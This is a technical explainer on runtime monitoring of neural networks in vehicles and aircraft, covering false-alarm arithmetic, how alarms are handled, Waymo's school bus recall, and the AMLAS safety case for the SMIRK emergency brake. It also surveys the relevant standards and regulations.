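In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) also built boxes from the network's wrong answers, so that a monitor can compare new activations with those from past mistakes. The semantic-heatmap monitor of Hu and colleagues makes a similar comparison using concepts.

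*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitoring method for aircraft that use a camera to land. The method first identifies the internal features on which the network's output depends, then rejects any output for which those features are missing. The network can give a confident answer when these features are missing, even if the image looks normal. According to the paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency already asks in its guidance for this internal representation to be monitored along with inputs and outputs, but methods for monitoring it were lacking.

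### Checking the output

The simplest output monitor sets a minimum confidence. Classifiers usually turn their scores s₁ to sₘ into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₘ))

Scores of 6, 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 0.98, and scores of 4, 2 and 1 give it 0.84. If the monitor requires a probability of at least 0.9, it accepts the first answer and raises an alarm for the second.

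This takes almost no extra work, but a wrong answer can have a high probability. Henzinger and colleagues trained a network on three kinds of clothing and tested it on a fourth. The network tended to assign nearly all the probability to one or two of the three classes, much as it did for familiar clothing. Its training had not rewarded low confidence on unfamiliar objects.

Checks against physics don't depend on the network's confidence. For example, a network might label an object as a pedestrian and draw a box 300 pixels tall around it, while radar measures its distance as 20 metres. If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, the object would be 300 × 20 / 1,000 = 6 metres tall. Either the box or the distance must be wrong, or the object isn't a person.

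Engineers can also check successive outputs against each other. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a monitor that flags objects with abnormal sizes or positions, labels that flip, and objects that vanish. A check for flipping labels would probably have raised an alarm before the Tempe crash, because the system's label for the woman switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times. The alarm would have helped only if the car had slowed down in response.

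### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

SelfOracle and the box monitor detect unfamiliar inputs, but a car's monitor needs to detect wrong outputs. A network may correctly detect a pedestrian in a costume it has never processed, yet miss one in ordinary clothes who is half hidden by a parked car. It may even have made the same mistake on similar images in training.

Suppose a network produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are wrong (all the numbers here are invented):

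| | Right output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | 946 | 4 |
| Unfamiliar input | 44 | 6 |

Suppose a car's neural network receives 50 unfamiliar inputs and produces 10 wrong outputs, 6 of them on unfamiliar inputs. A monitor that flags every unfamiliar input and nothing else gets a perfect score for novelty detection, but it misses 4 of the wrong outputs, and 44 of its 50 alarms are false. A monitor that flags only 20 of the unfamiliar inputs but 9 of the wrong outputs would score poorly as a novelty detector, but it might make the car safer.

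In experiments on popular datasets, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues found that ranking monitors by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs did not identify the one that was best at detecting errors (*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, 2022). They argue that researchers should judge monitors by whether they discard wrong outputs. A good monitor would then reject wrong outputs and accept right ones, however familiar the input. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also uses this standard.

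The two goals coincide when the input belongs to a class the network doesn't have. A classifier whose only classes are cars and lorries will be wrong about a tram whatever it outputs, so Henzinger and colleagues' test was fair for that case. The test is much less informative about images taken in fog, where the network may be right or wrong.

A drawback of judging monitors by errors is that engineers need labelled examples of those errors. They can collect some by testing, but not from situations that nobody has thought of. Novelty detection needs only normal data, so it is a reasonable extra check for those situations, provided engineers don't treat its detection rate as the share of errors it will catch.

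### The arithmetic of false alarms

Wrong outputs are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. For example, if 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a monitor that flags 80 per cent of wrong outputs and 20 per cent of right ones raises 8 real alarms and 198 false ones (0.2 × 990). Only about 4 per cent of its alarms (8 of 206) are real.

Improving the network lowers the share of alarms that are real. If only 1 output in 10,000 is wrong and the monitor is unchanged, about 1 alarm in 2,500 is real.

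Engineers can raise the threshold so that the monitor flags, say, 60 per cent of wrong outputs and 2 per cent of right ones. They can also keep the original threshold and require several frames to be flagged. Assume that each of the 1,000 cases lasts five frames, that the network is either right in all five or wrong in all five, and that the monitor's results on different frames are independent. The probability that the monitor flags three given consecutive frames is 0.8³ = 51 per cent when the network is wrong and 0.2³ = 0.8 per cent when it is right. The probability that it flags at least three of the five frames is 94 per cent when the network is wrong and 5.8 per cent when it is right.

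| Rule for an alarm | Alarms | Real alarms | Errors missed | Added delay at 10 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 206 | 8 | 2 | None |
| One frame, higher threshold | 26 | 6 | 4 | None |
| First three frames all flagged | 13 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 s |
| Three of five frames | 67 | 9 | 1 | 0.2 to 0.4 s |

The last rule catches more errors than a single frame and causes about 70 per cent fewer false alarms, but its delay could reduce the safety benefit. At 50 km/h, the car travels up to 5.6 metres before the vote is complete. In the earlier emergency-braking example, the network had about 14 metres in which to detect the pedestrian, so the vote could take up 40 per cent of that distance.

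The monitor's verdicts, like a detector's misses, may not be independent. If the monitor gives the same verdict on all five frames, the vote still produces 206 alarms, and they all come later. Engineers should therefore use recorded drives to measure the effect of the vote.

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how often the car would react. SelfOracle's evaluation used periods of about three seconds, or about 1,200 an hour. A rate of 4.6 per cent would mean roughly 55 false alarms an hour in normal conditions, and 0.2 per cent would mean two or three. Two or three an hour are too many if each one stops the car, but may be acceptable if each one only slows it a little.

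### What happens after an alarm

An alarm makes the car safer only if the response to it is safer than carrying on. One option is to switch to a *backup function*, such as a conventional program that brakes for any obstacle the radar detects, even a harmless one. With the first monitor in the table, the backup function would control the car about a fifth of the time, and passengers would notice the unnecessary braking.

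The backup also has to work from the car's position and speed at the time of the alarm. A car at 50 km/h needs about 16 metres to stop, so an alarm 10 metres from a pedestrian comes too late for any backup to prevent the collision. If heavy rain on the camera caused the alarm, a backup that uses the same camera is likely to fail as well.

A *safe stop* avoids the need for a second way of driving, but a stationary car can be a hazard. Stopping in a motorway lane risks a collision from behind, so the car may have to drive on to the hard shoulder using the component it was meant to stop relying on. A whole fleet may also stop at once. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a news summary that should be read with some caution, reports that Waymo robotaxis stalled at unlit traffic lights during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. They blocked streets and held up one emergency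 vehicle for 40 minutes, and at least 63 had to be retrieved manually.

The third option is a *handover* to a person. A driver in the car needs time to look up and understand the scene. A remote assistant can help many cars, but depends on what the screen shows and may make a mistake.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that was loading students with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and nobody was hurt. The car would have done better to stay stopped, so engineers have to treat the agent's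 answer as another input that can be wrong. For example, they could prevent a single "No" from overriding a camera that still detects flashing lights.

### Following an anomaly back to its cause

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at a side street beside a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus, past its extended stop arm and near students who were getting off. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo had already updated its software to stop its cars passing school buses before the investigation opened.

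Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a feature that moves the car out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

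Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October, installed it in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and decided in December to recall them. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

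Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the update. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so it covered roughly 16 million miles in that period, though not all with the faulty software.

An input monitor would probably not have helped. School buses are common, and the car had slowed or stopped for them, so it had apparently recognised them. The fault was in how two software features interacted, and engineers noticed it when they counted events across the fleet. The recall report doesn't specify whether the changed predictor is a neural network, but engineers would trace an anomaly in a trained component in the same way.

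The first step is to correct the requirements. Waymo's remedy was in effect a rule of priority, under which staying put for a school bus with active signals comes before clearing the way for other vehicles. A first attempt at a formula might be:

G [(car has stopped for bus and bus signals active) ⇒ v = 0]

The car in the first known event slowed to 5 mph but may never have stopped. If it didn't stop, this precondition was false and the formula was satisfied. The requirement "While the bus signals are active, the car shall not pass the bus" applies whether or not the car stops. A tool that checks requirements for conflicts, such as FRET, might have found the conflict between waiting and clearing the way, but only if engineers had written down both requirements and included the case where both apply.

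Each simulated test has to continue until the bus retracts its arm, because the failure happens after the car has stopped and a test that ended there would pass. Engineers should also vary the direction of approach, the length of the stop and the traffic behind, and repeat these scenarios whenever the predictor changes, even if the code for school buses has not changed. They could use the same requirement as a runtime monitor that raises an alarm if the planned path passes a bus with active signals.

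If the predictor is a trained component, engineers would also need to look in its training data for recordings of buses that stay stopped for a long time, and check that the labels show the bus waiting instead of about to leave. This requires good records from the road. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo which software version each car was running, whether it was inside its operational design domain, and when it had requested remote help. NHTSA also asked for video alongside the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. An investigator would need those predictions to see why the car moved.

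According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it. The same behaviour can also have other causes, such as the wrong answer from remote assistance in the Austin case. Engineers therefore have to keep counting occurrences of the behaviour after a fix, whatever they believe caused it.

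Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but violations are cited only if somebody notices them, and school buses run less often during the summer holidays. NHTSA had also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to assess Waymo's claim. If someone had checked 3,000 typical encounters since March and found no violations, the violation rate would be below 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence.

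## Assembling the evidence into a safety case

After engineers have written requirements, tested the network and designed a monitor, they still have to convince other people that the component is safe enough to use. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose the claim is that an emergency braking system detects pedestrians reliably enough on rural roads by day. The argument might be that the network met its target on images that represent those roads and weren't used in training. The evidence would be the test report and the records of where the images came from. A reviewer can accept the test report as accurate and still reject the case, for example because the images don't represent the roads.

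### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a trained component. They wrote it at the University of York, mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before use and don't change afterwards. It has six stages:

1. **Scope.** Engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet. A radar that also detects obstacles, for example, can reduce what they need from the network.
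2. **Requirements.** They translate these into something they can measure. "Identify pedestrians in their correct position" might become a limit on how much larger than the pedestrian the network's box may be.
3. **Data.** They specify what the data must contain, then collect separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. **Learning.** They train the network, record their choices and test it on the internal test data.
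5. **Verification.** People who did not develop the network test it on the verification data.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the network in the system, test the whole, and record which errors to expect and how the system responds to them.

Engineers who find a problem at any stage may have to return to an earlier one. Each stage ends with a diagram that links claims to evidence and marks the assumptions. One assumption is that the component was given the right requirements. AMLAS leaves checking this to the safety case for the whole system, so a flawless case for the network alone could still have missed the omitted requirements behind the Tempe crash. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS requirements always concern performance and robustness, so engineers who also want calibrated uncertainty have to add a requirement for it themselves.

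### SMIRK, an openly published emergency brake

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake they built for a driving simulator. They published the code, the data and the complete safety case for its trained component.

SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane asphalt road through open fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

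A radar detects an object and calculates when the car would hit it. If the collision is less than four seconds away, a network called YOLOv5 looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether the part of the image around the person resembles the training data, much as SelfOracle does for whole images. If it does, and the result passes a few fixed rules for physical plausibility, SMIRK brakes at full power.

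The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something else, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. A reviewer could reasonably question this, since an emergency brake matters most when the driver has not reacted.

SMIRK's main safety requirement is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team derived two requirements for the trained component from this, that it must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once a collision is less than four seconds away and that it must reject inputs that don't resemble the training data. They then added six performance requirements and four robustness requirements. The robustness requirements are that the component must work throughout the domain and identify pedestrians whatever their upright pose,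 size or appearance. These have no numerical limits of their own.

All the images came from the simulator. Eight human figures each moved through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, and five plain shapes, such as a cone and a cube, each crossed the road in 20 scenarios. Borg and colleagues divided the data by figure, so they never tested the network on a figure it had trained on. The training figures were two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and the verification figures were a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker. Different companies led the training and the verification.

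The table gives the results on the verification data for four performance requirements.

| Requirement | Network alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Identify at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss at most 7% within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 1 false detection per 1,000 images within 80 m | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| At most one miss within 80 m in 99% of five-image sequences | 99.87% | 97.7% |

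SMIRK also met the other two requirements. Its largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50, and it processed more than the required 10 images a second.

Without the autoencoder, the network made too many false detections. About half of these were pyramids. Most of the others were children the network found but marked with a badly fitting box, which would not cause ghost braking. The autoencoder rejected every plain shape, but it also rejected people, raising the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972.

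### The road worker

All 2,762 additional misses happened within 50 metres, and 92 per cent were of men. The only man in the verification data was the road worker, and the autoencoder probably treated his work clothes as unfamiliar. On the internal test data, where the figures were dressed more like those in training, it added only 20 misses.

Borg and colleagues don't report the road worker's results within 50 metres separately, but their other numbers allow an estimate of his miss rate. The three verification figures moved through the same scenarios, so he should appear in about a third of the 87,000 pedestrian images at that distance. The paper's counts for the child and the woman account for at most 336 of the 2,927 misses, so at least 2,591 must have been of him. His miss rate was therefore about 9 per cent, above the limit of 7 per cent, even though the average was 3.2 per cent.

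The effect in the car could be worse, because once the autoencoder has rejected an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly from then on and leaves the driver in control. This makes sense for preventing ghost braking, but if the object is a pedestrian, one rejected image could stop SMIRK from ever braking for that person.

### Testing the whole brake

Borg and colleagues then ran the complete system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a plain shape, and repeated them with values changed at random by up to 10 per cent. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian, including the road worker who appeared in four scenarios, and never for a shape. Even 50 successful runs with pedestrians would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 6 per cent, and only if the runs were a random sample of real encounters.

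The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the original 25 scenarios. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and braking reduced the car's speed from 11 to 3 metres a second. In the other, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres a second, which hit them at 15.99. The car and pedestrian would have taken about a second to meet, so prompt full braking should have reduced the speed by much more. The test log measures SMIRK's delay from the moment the radar predicts a collision, so it wouldn't reveal a late radar warning. A reviewer should ask for the speed recorded throughout that run.

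These collisions don't violate the main requirement, which is only to start braking. Whether that requirement is strong enough is a question for the safety case of the whole car.

Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they haven't systematically analysed how the safety case would carry over to one. The simulated background barely varies, so it contained few objects that the network could mistake for a person. They gave all pedestrians the same radar signature and all shapes another, simpler one, and acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. The case also excludes deliberate attacks and the car's other driver-assistance systems. Their industry partners were so wary of liability that the team removed most of the record of who contributed what, which they accept weakens the study.

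### Following one requirement to its evidence

Because misses tend to come in runs, the requirement for five-image sequences is one of the most important for safety. The case links it to the hazard like this:

1. The hazard is that SMIRK misses a pedestrian and doesn't brake.
2. SMIRK must therefore brake when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
3. To do so, the component must identify pedestrians once a collision is less than four seconds away.
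4. In 99 per cent of sequences of five images, which last half a second, it must not miss a pedestrian within 80 metres more than once.
5. The testers checked 152,090 sequences and found two or more misses in 3,499 of them, or 2.3 per cent.
6. They concluded that SMIRK met the requirement.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a 99 per cent requirement allows only 1 per cent of sequences to fail, and the testers used a limit of 3 per cent. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and one of the numbers may be a mistake. If 3 per cent is the intended limit, the team should correct the requirement and justify the weaker limit. As the requirements stand, SMIRK fails without the autoencoder because it makes too many false detections, and it fails with the autoencoder because too many sequences contain repeated misses.

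The sequences are also weaker evidence than one might expect from their number. They overlap, and those with pedestrians come from 1,848 scripted scenarios that use only three pedestrian figures. The camera car stood still in all of them, whereas a pedestrian in front of a moving car appears larger from one image to the next. The safety case lists this requirement as unrelated to the data requirements, so it contains no argument that the sequences resemble a real approach.

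### Whether structured arguments help

Engineers disagree about whether safety cases make such mistakes easier to find. Supporters say that people notice gaps when they have to write down how each piece of evidence supports a claim. SMIRK provides some evidence for this. When the team formally inspected its requirements, it added two missing ones, on pedestrians' size and appearance. Outsiders can also find the conflict between 1 and 3 per cent because the team published the requirement, the test and the result.

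Critics, including MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), argue that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the safety case for the British military's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, given its long record. He recommended that safety cases be kept but reformed.

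SMIRK also partly supports the critics. The testers recorded a pass although they had both the requirement and the result. Borg and colleagues identified children as the most troublesome group and showed that SMIRK met its limits for them, but they did not report the same check for the road worker. Many of the written arguments in the case list documents without explaining why those documents are sufficient.

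Neither example shows whether another method would have done better. It seems sensible to have a second team use the same evidence to argue that the component is unsafe.

### Questions for a reviewer

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, suggested questions for authorities to ask about AI. Some of the questions below are based on EASA's, and others on the problems in SMIRK.

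| Question | What to inspect |
|---|---|
| Where must nobody use the component, and how does the system detect that it has left its domain? | The domain specification, and recorded runs that cross its boundary |
| Is each limit the same in the requirement, the test and the result? | The three documents side by side |
| Who and what is missing from the training data? | A list of the people, places and conditions in each dataset |
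| Did the developers use the verification data? | Access records and the dates of changes to the network |
| Does every important group meet the limits with the monitor switched on? | Misses for each group and distance, as counts |
| How many independent encounters support each failure rate? | The number of separate encounters, not images |
| What happened in the worst runs? | Speed, position and detections throughout each run |
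| What does the system do after an alarm? | The monitor's rules, and runs in which it raised false alarms |
| Can the driver or operator do what the case assumes? | Tests with people who aren't expecting a failure |
| Is the tested version the one in use? | Identifiers for the weights, thresholds and monitor settings |
| What would make the case out of date? | The monitoring plan, with the limits that trigger a new review |

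### What the rules ask

Most of the relevant documents are standards or guidance, which bind a manufacturer only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires them.

For cars, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, such as when a network misses a road worker. Borg and colleagues used a draft of ISO 21448, which ISO published in 2022. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), supplements both standards for AI components. It is a Publicly Available Specification, a provisional document that ISO must later convert into another type or withdraw. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around a safety case. AMLAS is guidance only.

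The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is binding law and has been in force since August 2024, although its obligations apply in phases. It affects aviation through an amendment to the EU's main aviation safety regulation, and EASA is still working out the details. In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI. The Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) lists acceptable means of compliance and guidance material as part of the proposal. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its replies in September. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation, was due in 2026, but it had not appeared by September either.

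In June 2026, EASA also published a draft new issue of its concept paper on AI for consultation. The draft extends EASA's technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human intervention. Neither the draft nor the 2025 proposal is binding yet.

In 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance that sets out principles and plans but no requirements. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that the FAA and EASA are both developing guidance on adapting existing standards to AI.

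The industry's own standard for trained components in aircraft, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is late. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are writing it, aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed it as under development. Publication alone would not make it binding. *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* (Ryan, 2026) explains that, for small aeroplanes, manufacturers may use an industry standard the FAA has accepted to show compliance with the regulations, but they don't have to.

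For functional safety in general, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, describes risks and methods without setting requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, its successor, TS 22440, will set requirements covering AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI failures, and AI used to develop safety functions. TS 22440 was still a draft in spring 2026, when ISO/IEC closed comments on the part containing examples.

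According to EASA's conference paper, a tool that engineers use to produce evidence may not need approval of its own if someone fully and independently checks its output. If safety-related work relies on unchecked output, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. By that principle, engineers who use a vision-language model to label test images would have to check the labels or show that the model is reliable enough for the job.
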